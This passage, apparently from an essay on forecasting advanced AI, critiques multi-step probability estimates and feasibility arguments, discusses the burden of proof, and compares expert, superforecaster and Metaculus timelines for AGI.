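| Algorithms for such AI | 60% | 80% |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 80% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 85% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
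| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 12% |

A moderate increase in the probability of each step makes the result 30 times as large. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but reply that they kept the steps general and took seriously the condition that earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they assumed that a world on track for such AI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would also face a higher risk of war.

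That answers the crudest version of Yudkowsky's complaint, but the individual figures are still open to dispute. The 16 per cent for running costs relies on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, at least 100,000 times the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used. Raising only that 16 per cent to 80 per cent would increase the total to 2 per cent.

An equally easy mistake in the opposite direction is to push a probability up by listing alternative routes to an outcome. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about this. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 59 per cent, and anyone could raise that figure by adding a fifth route. The calculation that combined nine weak objections to explosive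 growth has the same problem, since a critic can always add a tenth.

### What ignorance can justify

Another of Nielsen's readers worried that his reasoning would give a respectable probability to any claim that nobody could refute, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen answered that we can give that claim a very low probability because we know a lot about spacecraft. Engineers control their weight so tightly, he said, that they would notice a teacup on a mission to Saturn.

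His answer works for the teapot, but ignorance can also justify a low probability. If we know only that a lottery has a thousand tickets, we should give each ticket one chance in a thousand of winning. Middling odds need some positive evidence. The brain and the performance of existing systems provide such evidence for the premise that people can build advanced AI. There is less evidence for runaway self-improvement, because estimates of its feedback fall on both sides of the threshold.

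In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to a related habit of imagining a distant technology, failing to think of anything that would stop it, and concluding that it will probably arrive. He thought that this "argument from absence of counterarguments" gets weaker the further ahead we look, because there is more time to discover an unexpected reason why the goal was the wrong one. He accepted that superintelligent AI was compatible with the known laws of physics, but he didn't think we could conclude much about the next century from that.

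Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that the more distant future isn't always harder to predict. We may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, yet be confident that she will have arrived after five hours. This is a good reply if people keep wanting to reach the same destination, but Aaronson worries that they will learn something on the way that changes their minds.

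Aaronson also guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. Progress since then favours Yudkowsky, at least on this point. But his argument also works against early dates, because people who don't know how to build something can't tell that it is close.

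### Whether the feasibility argument needs a trend

Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom set two conditions for a "posthuman" future, in which technology has radically changed the human condition. Current trends in technological development must continue indefinitely, and superintelligence must be feasible. If the feasibility argument really required the first condition, it would depend on the trend argument.

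Bostrom's condition is weaker. He conjectures that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He allows that this could be false, since some possible technology might be too difficult for any amount of effort, or people might never choose to develop it. But the conjecture doesn't require progress to follow any particular curve. Bostrom doubts that technology as a whole has improved exponentially, and cites the historian Vaclav Smil, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

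"Progress continues" is a much weaker claim than "progress is exponential". Suppose advanced AI requires another 50 years of progress at today's pace.

| Progress each year | Time until advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Rises by 7 per cent a year | 22 years |
| Stays the same | 50 years |
| Falls by 1 per cent a year | 69 years |
| Falls by 3 per cent a year | Never |

Advanced AI arrives in three of the four cases, and only one of those involves exponential growth. In the other case, people keep making progress forever, but it adds up to only about 33 years' worth. The feasibility argument therefore needs an extrapolation too, because it assumes that progress won't fade too quickly for people to reach the goal. That assumption is far easier to defend than a constant doubling time, but it leaves the date almost completely open.

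Bostrom notes that if a technology requires many steps, each of them feasible, the number of steps is a reason to expect delay rather than failure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would mostly agree. They think that AI of this kind will probably arrive eventually, with much better odds after 2043, and that it will have an enormous impact. They accept something close to both premises of the feasibility argument and reject only an early date.

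### The burden of proof

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. They argue that the two camps disagree more about history than about engineering. Each camp has to take a view on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. Fisher and Severini don't think science can settle any of these questions. Kurzweil and Modis, for instance, looked at much the same milestones and fitted different curves to them.

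They argue that the transformationalists have more to prove, because transformationalists have to be right on every question. In their account, someone who thinks AGI is near must show that machine intelligence is feasible, that history is a reliable guide over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all three.

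This is logically correct, because a set of claims is never more likely to be true together than the least likely claim is on its own. It matters most for people who predict an early date. The undated feasibility argument doesn't depend on exponential improvement, so its supporters have less to prove. Sceptics who are confident that AI won't transform society also have something to prove, since they must name a premise that probably fails. Someone who thinks that nobody can predict technology over the long term can't justify that confidence.

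Fisher and Severini also underrate the evidence. Tests of AI on unfamiliar problems provide evidence about whether machines can do intellectual work, even if they can't settle what intelligence is.

### Where the dates come from

The feasibility argument would be just as sound whether advanced AI arrived in 2030 or 2230, so a date has to come from elsewhere, usually a trend, a survey or somebody's judgement. Bostrom warns against confusing "sudden" with "soon". An intelligence explosion might take only months but not start for two centuries, and a gradual transformation might already have begun.

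The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If most of the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median date for that agreement is 2050.

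Given that condition, which is easy to miss, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so the chance reaches 50 per cent at a later date.

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Their median forecast was 50 years away in 2020, and by July 2026 it had moved to October 2032.

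| Who | Event | Forecast | Use of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | AGI, by the demanding definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Left to each expert |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 | Left to each forecaster |
| Metaculus users | "General AI", including robotics | Median October 2032 | Left to each user |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | Left to each user |
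| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion | Probably 2027 | His group's model extends METR's time horizons |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all work cheaply | 0.4 per cent by 2043 | For the cost of hardware |

The two Metaculus dates come from the same website and method but are four years apart, so much of the gap must come from the definitions. 80,000 Hours criticises the stricter definition for requiring robotics while leaving out long projects and new scientific insights. A system could therefore meet that definition without being advanced AI, or fail it despite being able to do most intellectual work.

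Kokotajlo's forecast relies most openly on a trend. His group, the AI Futures Project, starts from METR's time horizons and then adds an estimate of how much AI will speed up its own development. The dispute over the shape of the *AI 2027* curve therefore bears directly on his date. That dispute matters less to the surveys, but they aren't independent of trends either. The institute's panel also forecasts METR's time horizons, and its members have presumably seen the same charts.

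### How far to trust the surveys

Survey results reflect the outlook of the people who answer. Fisher and Severini suspect that enthusiasm for the singularity influenced the surveys Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. In one, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

The newer panel seems to lean the other way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known AI benchmarks. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but a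 modest one, because AI has improved faster on benchmarks than in real work.

The experts also disagree a lot, which a median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The wording of questions is another problem. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers found an error in the framing of a question about what panelists would later conclude. The AGI question also depends on whether the panel later agrees, so the answers are partly predictions about other experts.

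Even if we knew when advanced AI would arrive, we would not know when its effects would follow. Multiplying the panel's rough 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 by the illustrative 70 per cent chance that advanced AI brings large change gives 28 per cent, or 18 per cent if the change has to come through runaway self-improvement. Both figures are the chance that AGI exists by 2050 and transforms the world at some point afterwards. That could be decades later if companies and governments adopt it as slowly as factories adopted electric motors.
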